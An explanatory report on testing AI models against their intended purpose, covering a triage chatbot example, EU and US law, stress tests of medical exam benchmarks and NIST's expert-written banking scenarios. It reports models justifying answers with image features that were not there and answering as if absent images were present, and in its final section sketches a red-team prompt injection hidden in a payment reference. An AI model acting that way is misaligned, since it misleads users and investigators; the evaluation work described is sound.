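# Testing AI models against their intended purpose with use cases written by domain experts

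## What it means to test a model against its intended purpose

Testing an AI model against its intended purpose means finding out whether it does the specific job someone plans to use it for, with the people and under the conditions that job involves. In an expert-written test, practitioners such as doctors or bank specialists write the cases, set the standard of success, and often judge the answers. The common alternative is generic accuracy evaluation, which scores a model by its share of correct answers on a fixed question set that wasn't built for a particular use. The best-known such set in medicine is MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. OpenAI's models score above 95% on it, according to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration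 (FDA).

Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot that tells worried people how urgently they need care. A user describes a symptom, and the chatbot recommends a level of care, called a disposition: stay at home, see a doctor this week, go to an emergency department now, or call an ambulance. The company could report the model's MedQA score or the share of users who end up at the right level of care. The MedQA score is the percentage of exam questions the model answers correctly, and each question includes the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options. But for a user to end up at the right level of care, several things usually have to go right in sequence.

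Suppose 100 people use the chatbot and 80 of them mention the facts that matter, such as a pain that spreads to the left arm. If we generously assume that the chatbot matches its 95% exam score in those 80 conversations, it recommends the right level of care to 76 users. If three quarters of the 76 follow that advice, 57 people reach the right level of care. Perhaps 8 of the other 43 also get there, because they ignore bad advice or because a relative insists. The total is then 65 out of 100, compared with the exam score of 95%. These numbers are illustrative, and any of them could be far off. If 62 of the 100 would have reached the right level of care without a chatbot, the product adds three percentage points. The 62 is the baseline, which is what people achieve on the same task without the model or with their usual tools, and an exam score doesn't include that comparison.

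Even a count of users can mislead if it combines those who have an emergency with those who don't. If 5 in 100 users have an emergency, a chatbot that never recommends emergency care is right about "emergency or not" 95 times out of 100 but misses all five emergencies. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) works through the same arithmetic for clinical notes. One remedy it suggests is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the model catches) and specificity (the share of non-emergencies that it correctly identifies). Here that gives (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. For a scale with several levels of urgency, it suggests weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. However, the usual weights penalise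 sending someone with a heart attack home as much as calling an ambulance for a cold, so this measure also needs checking before anyone uses it for triage.

The intended purpose of the chatbot is the use it is meant for, including who uses it, on whom and under what conditions. For example, it might be meant for adults at home who ask about themselves or their children, with no clinician in the conversation. A use case is an application of the chatbot to a particular need, with a measurable outcome. One example is telling a parent at night whether a feverish baby needs a doctor. A scenario is one concrete, testable instance of a use case, such as a seven-week-old with a temperature of 38.6 °C whose mother types that he feels hot and won't feed. Testers often write a scenario up as a vignette, a short description of a patient or client. A purpose covers many use cases and each use case covers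 countless scenarios, so any test can include only a sample of them.

How far a sample of use cases can support a claim about a model's intended purpose depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A medical exam may measure knowledge well but triage poorly. Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which MedQA scores did not predict how the same models did on AgentClinic-MedQA, where they had to hold a conversation and call on tools. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap across healthcare, where models have impressive exam results but few are in successful clinical use. A test written by experts can still have poor construct validity. If a doctor writes tidy vignettes, for example, the test measures how well a chatbot advises people who supply tidy information.

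Testers also have to decide which outcome to measure. A proxy outcome is an easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. For the chatbot, testers could record an expert's rating of the reply, the disposition in the reply, where the user went next, or the user's health a month later. Each is harder to measure than the one before it and closer to what the user cares about. Testers can have good reasons to choose an earlier outcome. McKinney and colleagues point out that an outcome such as mortality has more clinical meaning, but many other things affect it, and an outcome closer to the model's output is easier to attribute to the model. A proxy becomes a problem when nobody has checked that it correlates with the outcome it stands in for.

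### The model and the system around it

So far "the chatbot" has referred to both a model and a system. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), describes the model as the core engine, typically a large language model, and the system as the complete product around it. The triage company might add standing instructions, a search function over medical guidelines, a filter on inputs and outputs, and a memory of earlier conversations. An exam given directly to the model tests none of these parts, yet any of them could compensate for a weak model or make a good one fail. For example, a filter that blocks talk of self-harm might cut off a user who needs an ambulance.

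The same type of failure can take different forms in a general-purpose model and in a specific application. Singapore AISI gives the example of hallucination, where a model produces false information. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. The institute therefore advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory.

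That advice is in tension with ordinary laboratory practice. McKinney and colleagues suggest locking the model version, reducing the randomness of its output, and sending each case as a fresh, single-turn request so that earlier cases cannot influence later ones. These steps make results cleaner and easier to repeat, but they can also make the test less like the product if the product remembers its users, runs at other settings and changes with every update. A locked test without memory is a good way to compare models, while a decision about releasing the chatbot needs evidence about the chatbot as people will use it.

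The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, draws a similar line. It defines general-purpose AI models separately from the systems based on them, and its testing duty for high-risk uses applies to systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *Life Sciences and Healthcare* that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, one module with a high-risk use can make the entire system high-risk.

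### Intended purpose and intended use in law

The AI Act also makes "intended purpose" a legal term. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it means "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The evidence for the purpose is what the provider has written in instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The same article defines a system's performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". On that definition, an exam score measures performance only for a system whose purpose is to pass exams. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either definition, as the marked-up version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's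 *Article 3* page shows.

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to make sure through testing that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose. They must test before the system goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. For the chatbot, a probabilistic threshold might be catching at least 98% of emergencies, but Article 9 does not specify any metrics or thresholds. It also does not require providers to have doctors write the cases. Providers must evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, such as a teenager turning to a chatbot meant for adults.

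None of this applies yet to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those products include medical devices, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (*Next stop on the digital omnibus*). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them, and its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment bodies.

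The triage chatbot would probably count as high-risk, though the legal route depends on what it does and how the company presents it. Annex III covers emergency healthcare patient triage systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) quotes this category and includes the example of a mental health crisis chatbot that sorts contacts by severity and urgency without making a clinical assessment. A chatbot that assesses symptoms clinically may well fall under medical device law instead, with the later date.

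Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that markets a general assistant cannot rule out emergency use merely by excluding it in the terms of service if the company's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote that use. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything, without consistent limits, its intended purpose also includes high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, on which the Commission invited comments until 23 July 2026, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

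In American medical device law, a product's "intended use" determines the nature and extent of FDA oversight, according to the National Law Review. The current rule, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, dates from 2021 and equates intended use with the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. However, an authorised device does not acquire a new intended use solely because the firm knows that health care providers use it in an unapproved way. This exception does not mention members of the public, who would be the triage chatbot's users.

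As written, the American rule is broader than the EU definition, since design and distribution count as evidence alongside the firm's own words. The EU draft guidelines narrow the difference because they take into account what a system can feasibly do. Under both laws, the purpose to test against may be wider than the one in the specification. If the advertisements show people asking about chest pain at midnight, the test should include that use.

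### Building an expert-written test

Building such a test takes seven steps. The order matters, because each choice limits the ones after it.

1. State the purpose. The testers write down who will use the system, about whom, in what setting, and what it should give them. Garcia and colleagues argue that the intended use should guide the choice of evaluation method, so a mistake here spreads to everything else. A purpose as loose as "answers health questions" gives no ground for including or leaving out any case.

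2. Choose the cases. Singapore AISI recommends mapping the topics, likely failures and levels of difficulty first and then sampling from each. For studies that use real patients, McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive cases, which brings in the equivocal presentations that fill ordinary practice. The two methods pull apart for the chatbot: consecutive users would include few emergencies, and a sample with plenty of emergencies would no longer resemble the users. Experts who choose from memory may favour textbook or dramatic cases, and the score then describes a population that the chatbot will rarely meet.

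3. Write them. Each vignette should contain only what the user would know at that moment. McKinney and colleagues warn about cases that leak later events, such as a test of sepsis detection that mentions the antibiotics already given. New cases have an advantage over published case reports, which may be in the model's training data. The main danger is that doctors write as they would speak to other doctors, supplying facts that a frightened layperson would never think to type.

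4. Fix the standard of success. For a disposition this can be a single reference answer, perhaps the consensus of a panel. For free text, testers generally use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader checks the answer against. The weights deserve as much care as the criteria. Suppose the right disposition earns 10 points, and ten lesser virtues, such as plain wording and a kind tone, earn 2 points each. A reply that sends a heart attack home can then score 20 out of 30, or 67%.

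5. Choose the graders. Human experts can judge whether an error would have changed a patient's care, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent with one another. A model grader, a language model that applies the rubric in their place, is cheap enough for thousands of answers. Its reliability can vary with the material. VeriFact, a model grader that checks hospital summaries against patient records, agreed with the reference standard on 93% of sentences in model-written summaries but only 67% in human-written ones, Garcia and colleagues report. Model graders may also favour longer answers, or answers from their own model, and any such error passes straight into the score of the model under test.

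6. Choose a baseline. Researchers can compare the model with physicians, physicians who use it with physicians who do not, or the model alone with the model and a physician together. For the triage chatbot, a fair comparison would be what worried people do now: search the web, ring an advice line, ask a relative. A comparison with the wrong group can make the same chatbot look dangerous beside an emergency physician and excellent beside no advice at all.

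7. Set a pass mark. Singapore AISI describes two approaches for cases where no universal standard exists. Evaluators can name failures that they will not accept whatever the overall score, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to wait until morning. They can also set the mark by comparison, with an earlier version of the system, a similar product or human performance. In either case they need to do it before the results come in, since a company that picks its threshold afterwards can always pass.

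## Medical exam scores and what stress tests showed about them

MedQA, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2021, takes its questions from medical board exams. A typical question describes a patient in a few sentences and asks for a diagnosis, a cause or the next step. For example, a question might describe a 58-year-old man who has had crushing chest pain for an hour and whose electrocardiogram shows ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF, then ask which coronary artery is most likely blocked. The model picks one of four or five options, and a program checks its choice against the answer key. Random guessing would score 20% to 25%.

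Every exam question counts the same, so missing a heart attack lowers the score as much as missing a vitamin deficiency. The model can't ask the patient anything, and it gets no credit for saying it is unsure.

Medical exams are popular tests for AI models in large part because they are convenient. The computer scientist Deborah Raji, interviewed in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, called them the most available medical tests, easy to compile, upload and run. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) also complain in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that developers favour exam questions over data from clinical work. But there are also good reasons to use exams, since a fixed answer key needs no paid graders, anyone can rerun the test, and scores from different laboratories are at least roughly comparable.

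Frontier models have little room left to improve on MedQA. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 97.4% of 500 questions from the exam in a comparison that Nature Medicine published in June 2026, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. It missed only 13 questions, and a few ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key would account for much of that. MedQA can still identify a weak model, but it no longer distinguishes very well between the best ones.

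### Six stress tests

A high score doesn't show whether a model worked from the patient's findings or used a shortcut, such as remembering the question from its training data or picking up on exam writers' habits. A stress test changes the question and checks whether the score responds as it should. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing if the change removes information that the answer depends on, and stay about the same if the change leaves the medical problem intact.

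*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports six stress tests run at Microsoft Research on OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-VL2. Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions that pair a short case with a medical image, from two question sets named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. MedQA has a similar question format but contains only text, so the results on images do not apply to it directly.

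The preprint gives these accuracies, in per cent, for the five stronger models:

| Model | NEJM set, with / without image | 175 questions that need the image, with / without | 40 questions, original / swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 | 83.3 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 | 80.8 / 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 | 76.7 / 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 58.9 / 33.7 | 71.7 / 37.5 |
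| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 | 36.7 / 41.7 |

The first test removed the image from every question. GPT-5's score fell 13 points on the NEJM set but fewer than four on the JAMA set, from 86.6% to 82.9%. The text may be enough to answer the question, so a small loss does not necessarily mean that the model cheated. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged the JAMA set mostly solvable from text and the NEJM set demanding in both reasoning and image reading. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read images.

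The second test used only 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer properly without the image. Often the text was just "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. Guessing would get about 35 right, and GPT-5 got 66 without the images. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it usually refused to answer, and accuracy counts refusals as errors. A doctor would want a system to refuse when it has not received the picture.

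The researchers used the third and fourth tests to look for the source of the extra correct answers. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images by about six points but did not lower o4-mini's. In one question about a skin disease, three models chose dermatomyositis without the picture and chose it again after it moved from second place to last, so they were not relying on its position. The researchers then replaced the wrong options (the distractors) with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, the level expected from guessing. Its earlier advantage must have depended on seeing the right answer alongside the original distractors. GPT-5 could have memorised the questions, or it could have a general sense of which option in a group an exam writer would make correct.

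These two tests look much less damning when the models can see the image. Shuffling the options raised GPT-5's accuracy with images from 66.3% to 70.9%, and only o4-mini's accuracy fell. Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that leading systems flip answers under trivial prompt changes, but individual answers may have flipped in both directions without lowering the average. Replacing all the distractors raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%, as one would expect, since a doctor looking at a rash would also find the choice easier with four irrelevant alternatives.

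The fifth test replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, which changed the correct answer but left the text the same. A model that had only memorised the question would keep its old answer. Accuracy fell by 24 to 34 points in four of the five models, which the researchers attribute to memorised pairings of images and answers. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because GPT-5 still answered about half of the altered questions correctly, well above chance, so it often followed the new image. In one example with a picture of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one, so they seem more likely to have misread the image than to have recalled a memorised answer. The replacement images came from a Google image search, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been harder than the originals.

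In the sixth test, the researchers asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. They also found explanations that justified correct answers with image features that did not exist. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the image.

The study also combines the first five tests into a robustness score, which needs careful interpretation. Under the formula in the study's appendix, GPT-4o scores roughly 0.95 out of 1 and GPT-5 roughly 0.83, even though GPT-5 was more accurate in every test that included an image. Some of GPT-4o's advantage comes from refusing to answer without images, which deserves credit. But the formula also counts the rise in accuracy with easier distractors as fragility, and a model with low initial accuracy has less room to drop when the image changes.

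The most telling result about intended purpose may be one in the appendix. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM set and 17 on the JAMA set, but it was slightly worse at writing chest X-ray reports, scoring 0.140 against 0.153 on a measure of how well the clinical findings match those in a radiologist's report. MedVERSA, a specialist model, scored 0.273.

### Evidence from newer models

These models were old by the time the journal published the study. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, and by June 2026 OpenAI and Google had moved on to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gu and colleagues found that performance under stress improved modestly from one generation to the next. If the problem were only that the models were weak, it might since have disappeared.

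By late 2025, models could still answer many image-based questions without seeing the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six image and video benchmarks, three of them medical. Without any images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual scores. For every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

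The share of its score that a model keeps without images somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 71% of its score. GPT-5.1's results are more convincing evidence. When the image was missing and the researchers didn't mention it, the model answered as if it could see one. When they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower in most question categories. Benchmark builders often ask models to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image, so they have probably missed many.

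The team trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions. Without receiving any images, the model outperformed all the frontier models on a held-out test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A system can therefore reach the top of this benchmark without being able to look at an X-ray, which makes it hard to justify using the score to choose one for a hospital. The result does not prove that frontier models use the same patterns in the questions, since they had no such training.

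Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, which covers microscopy. The 15.4% score is below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter itself probably explains part of the fall. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions, so the filter would remove many questions by luck alone, including ones a model tends to guess correctly. The researchers therefore advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures. GPT-5.1 also overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM after the filtering.

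Two later papers test image use in other ways. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to several systems and swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer. One system answered yes regardless of the image. Four others used the image, but after the swap they still gave about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes asking each question in five versions, with the real image, a blank one, one with scrambled pixels, no image, and a similar-looking image chosen to mislead. Comparing the results helps show how much of a score comes from the image and how much from the text.

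When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a skin picture that they had not attached, melanoma was among its common answers. If users can send photographs to a product like the triage chatbot, a failed upload could therefore produce a frightening diagnosis with no warning that anything had gone wrong. The main models in these benchmark tests date from 2025, and it is not known whether those of late 2026 would do the same. A developer can easily check its own product by sending it questions with the image missing.

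### What medical benchmarks usually omit

Most medical benchmarks would not have caught any of this. Ma and colleagues scored 53 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that 50 (94%) had no way of testing robustness, or whether performance holds up when inputs vary. They also found that 51 (96%) did not test whether a model can express uncertainty, and 49 (92%) did not address contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A revised version of the survey covers 56 benchmarks and finds the same 50 lacking robustness tests and the same 51 lacking uncertainty tests, so those shares drop to 89% and 91%. The original percentages still appear in other work, such as *Measuring What Matters* (Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026).

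Three researchers scored each benchmark from its public papers, code and websites, and settled disagreements by discussion. Some developers may have run checks they never described, so the percentages measure what developers documented. Some omissions are easy to repair, since anyone can shuffle the options or delete an image in an existing benchmark, as the Microsoft team did. Contamination is much harder to fix, because a question that has been on the internet for years may be in the training data of every major model.

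The survey also found gaps more relevant to a model's intended purpose. In the revised version, only 21 of the 56 benchmarks used scenarios that closely resembled real clinical situations. In the original, 19 of 53 measured a single dimension, such as accuracy. For the triage chatbot, the lack of uncertainty testing might matter most, since asking about one more symptom can be safer than answering confidently.

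Only 5% of studies evaluating medical models used real patient data, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a systematic review by Bedi, Liu and colleagues published in JAMA in January 2025. Inside Precision Medicine and Science News both cite this figure. The review covers studies of earlier models, and the share may have risen since.

Scores vary much more when researchers test a wider range of work than they do on exams. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses into five categories that clinicians validated. On a scale from 0 to 1, models scored 0.74–0.85 on documentation, 0.61–0.76 on clinical decision support and 0.53–0.63 on administrative work, according to Desikan and colleagues. The tasks use different measures, so a 0.6 on one is not necessarily worse than a 0.7 on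 another, and the scores can't be read as exam percentages. They are still more relevant than licensing exam scores to a hospital that wants help with paperwork.

### General models against specialist clinical tools

These weaknesses would matter less if exam scores still ranked systems by how well they do real work. The June 2026 comparison in Nature Medicine gives some evidence that they do. It was first released as a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The journal version compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools doctors use to look up medical evidence.

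The first of three tests used the set of 500 MedQA questions. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The third used 100 queries that physicians at NYU Langone Health had put to an in-house version of GPT. Three clinicians from a US group of 12 judged each reply to these queries for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

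TechTarget reports the following results:

| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Physician queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | upper tier |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | upper tier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | upper tier |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | lower tier |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | lower tier |

All three tests put the general models ahead of the specialist tools. The order within each group was almost the same on MedQA and HealthBench, except that Gemini and GPT swapped first and second place. On the physician queries, the specialist tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. MedQA predicted which systems doctors would prefer fairly well for a cheap multiple-choice exam.

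MedQA did much worse at showing how large the differences between systems were. Claude beat OpenEvidence by 0.6 points on MedQA, which is three questions out of 500 and could easily be chance. On HealthBench the gap was 14.4 points, and the clinicians placed the two systems in different tiers. A hospital that looked only at the exam would have concluded that they were about equally good. Five systems are also too few to show that the pattern is general. In a later study, exam scores did not predict how well members of the public did with a model's help.

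Both vendors rejected the comparison. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and "irredeemable methodological flaws", and wrote to the journal to demand a retraction. According to the company, the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing in-house product, and the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the rules of its institution and the journal. UpToDate criticised the small sample, which outsiders could not reproduce, and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, had argued in *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026), a month before the journal version appeared, that exam-style scores can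 hide omissions and unsupported claims.

OpenEvidence's main technical objection was contamination, which the journal's peer reviewers had also raised. The objection is serious for the first two tests because MedQA and HealthBench are both public. But it is unclear which tools contamination favoured, because the specialist vendors do not disclose their underlying models, which may also have been trained on the test questions. Contamination is unlikely to explain the results of the third test, which the researchers added in response to the reviewers, because its queries came from a hospital's internal system. The researchers published the grading rubric and some sample queries but not the full set. UpToDate therefore has grounds to complain about reproducibility, though publishing all the queries would make them less useful for testing future models.

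The physician queries have a different weakness. They may suit general models because they came from doctors who had chosen to ask a general chatbot. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that an overall ranking would also favour these models because they are more fluent and conversational. She and Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, still found this part of the study the most compelling. Neither was involved in the research. A later preprint found the opposite, ranking OpenEvidence first, but the company helped to develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

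One ranking may not suit every purpose. Rodman, for example, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A hospital that wants a tool for checking doses would learn more from a few hundred dose questions written by its own pharmacists than from MedQA or a sample of everything its doctors ask.

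## Turning bank specialists' use cases into test scenarios

Those pharmacists would know which dosing mistakes matter, but they may never have written a test case. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn that kind of knowledge into scenarios that someone else can test. Specialists describe a use of AI on a short worksheet, a language model expands it into many scenarios, and people review the drafts. The researchers, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University, tried the method on financial services, partly because banks have long experience of managing risk.

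The researchers are mainly concerned that AI evaluations are hard to compare. Two tests of "AI for banking" may use completely different scenarios, and evaluators often don't explain how they chose the scenarios.

### The worksheet

The specialists named filing suspicious activity reports (SARs) as one use. Banks file these reports to alert the authorities to suspected money laundering or fraud. An investigator collects the transactions and the customer's details, then writes a narrative explaining why the activity looks suspicious. According to *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), drafting SARs by hand is slow and subjective, which often leads to late filings and uneven quality. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent drafts the narrative for an investigator to revise and another checks the draft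 against regulatory rules.

Choong and colleagues published the name of the SAR use case but not a completed worksheet for it. The table lists the worksheet's six elements, and the entries in its last column are hypothetical.

| Element | What the specialist writes | Hypothetical entry for SARs |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | A targeted application of AI to a specific business need, with a measurable outcome | A generative model drafts SAR narratives from case files, cutting drafting time from four hours to two |
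| Sector | The sector and any sub-sector | Financial services, retail banking |
| Users | Direct users, who operate the system, and indirect users, whom its output affects | Direct: the bank's investigators. Indirect: customers named in reports, and the police who read them |
| Intended outcomes | The system's purpose, the users' goals and the organisation's objectives | Accurate, complete narratives that the bank files on time |
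| Expected impacts | Benefits and opportunities, costs and risks | More time for investigation, but also invented details that make an innocent customer look guilty |
| Performance indicators | Measures of how well the system works and how useful it is | Drafting time, factual errors per report, share of drafts that a reviewer rejects |

Listing indirect users can change what a test measures. Investigators might say in a survey that they love the drafting tool, but the bank would learn nothing from their answers about the customers in the reports. Those customers normally never learn that a report exists, so they can't correct a mistake in it.

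The worksheet has no separate entry for working conditions, such as how long an investigator has to check each draft. These conditions could matter as much as the model's quality, because an investigator with five minutes will miss errors that one with an hour would catch.

Before using the worksheet with banks, the researchers tried it with experts in healthcare, online content moderation and intelligence analysis. Several of the finance specialists later suggested adding an explicit entry for risks and ways to reduce them. The researchers left it out because the negative impacts already cover risks and each organisation handles mitigation as part of its wider risk management. This keeps the form short, but testers still need to know about some mitigations. For example, a bank can tolerate more errors in the first draft of a report if a second investigator reads every one.

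### Which uses the specialists chose

The researchers recruited 17 specialists by email from an existing AI community. They sent the worksheet in advance, then held online meetings of about an hour, each with two researchers and two to four specialists from the same organisation. The specialists came from some of the five largest US financial institutions and from an industry-led cybersecurity non-profit.

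The researchers asked for each organisation's "top" uses of AI that were not proprietary, and left "top" undefined. The specialists mostly chose uses that could make a large difference to productivity or efficiency. The discussions produced six use cases:

- defending against cyberattacks
- helping software developers
- gathering and summarising financial crime cases
- filing SARs
- writing credit memos, which support decisions about loans
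- supporting staff in internal call centres

All six use cases are internal, with bank employees as the direct users. The specialists called their industry "risk averse" and said that with customers they "can't get it wrong". Choong and colleagues suggest that this caution may explain the lack of customer-facing uses, or that the specialists were reluctant to discuss such uses with outsiders. The request for non-proprietary examples may also have excluded some uses. A bank that plans to offer customers a chatbot would find little in this set to test it with, even though mistakes with customers could do the most direct harm.

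Internal uses can hurt customers too. In one of the later scenarios, AI writes credit memos for mortgages and personal loans. The applicant never talks to the model, but an error in the memo could lead the bank to deny them the loan.

Three of the use cases (cyber defence, software development and call centres) would fit almost any large company, so their scenarios are easier to reuse in other sectors but draw less on knowledge specific to banking. The sample also leans towards big institutions. Several specialists pointed out that smaller ones have less capacity to build or adapt their own AI and may depend more on vendors, so their most important uses could differ.

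### From six use cases to 107 scenarios

A complete scenario adds four elements to those on the worksheet: a title, a one-sentence description, a narrative and an evaluation objective. The narrative is a concrete story in which someone uses the system, and the evaluation objective is what testers should look for. Choong and colleagues wrote their scenarios for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, but they say the method would also suit other kinds of test.

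The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, to draft the scenarios in three stages:

1. Titles and descriptions. The model received the name of the use case, the sector and the impacts that the specialists had mentioned. The researchers checked that each scenario it proposed was realistic and distinct from the others.
2. Users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and performance indicators. The model wrote these for each approved title. To cover risks consistently, the researchers used a list of generative AI risks that NIST had published in 2024.
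3. Narratives and evaluation objectives. The model wrote these from the approved material, and the researchers checked whether the result was ready for a real evaluation.

Two team members reviewed every scenario, and the team adjusted the prompts until the output was consistent. Reviewing after each stage lets reviewers drop a poor idea while it is only a title. If the model wrote whole scenarios at once, reviewers would have to read a page of plausible detail before noticing that a scenario doesn't match how banks work.

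The result was 107 scenarios, 16 to 21 for each use case. The 18 about suspicious activity reports (SARs) include managing filing deadlines, deciding when continuing suspicious activity needs another report, and checking reports before submission. One is titled "Narrative generation assistance" and described as "AI helps generate comprehensive narratives for SAR filings based on available case data."

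The published appendix gives only titles and descriptions for the SAR scenarios, so the rest of this example is hypothetical, starting with what the second stage might add. The direct user is an investigator, and the indirect users include the customer and the police. The main benefit is speed, and the main risk is that the draft contains a claim the evidence doesn't support. Performance indicators might be minutes per report and unsupported statements per draft.

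In the third stage, the narrative might describe an investigator at a regional bank who opens the file of a landscaping company. Over 16 days, the company made nine cash deposits at three branches, each deposit slightly below the amount that triggers an automatic report, and then sent most of the money abroad. The file also contains a branch manager's note that the company collects a lot of cash every spring. The investigator asks the system for a draft and has 20 minutes to check it.

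The evaluation objective might be to find out whether testers can get the system to include a false statement or leave out the manager's note. They could add transactions from another company with a similar name, to see whether the system mixes up the two companies in its draft. They could also use a payment's reference field to hide an instruction telling the model to describe the foreign transfer as wages. A real customer could try that, since customers often write those references themselves.

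Before this can be used as a test, someone still has to create the case file, decide what counts as a good draft and set a pass mark. Choong and colleagues leave turning scenarios into working measurements to future research.

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) proposes breaking each broad requirement into acceptance criteria that a grader can check against a single response with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". For example, "do not increase transmission risk" is too vague to grade for a chatbot that advises people during a measles outbreak, so one of its criteria is that the chatbot must ask about vaccination status when it doesn't know it. Domain experts weight each criterion by how bad a failure would be, and they sign off the final report.

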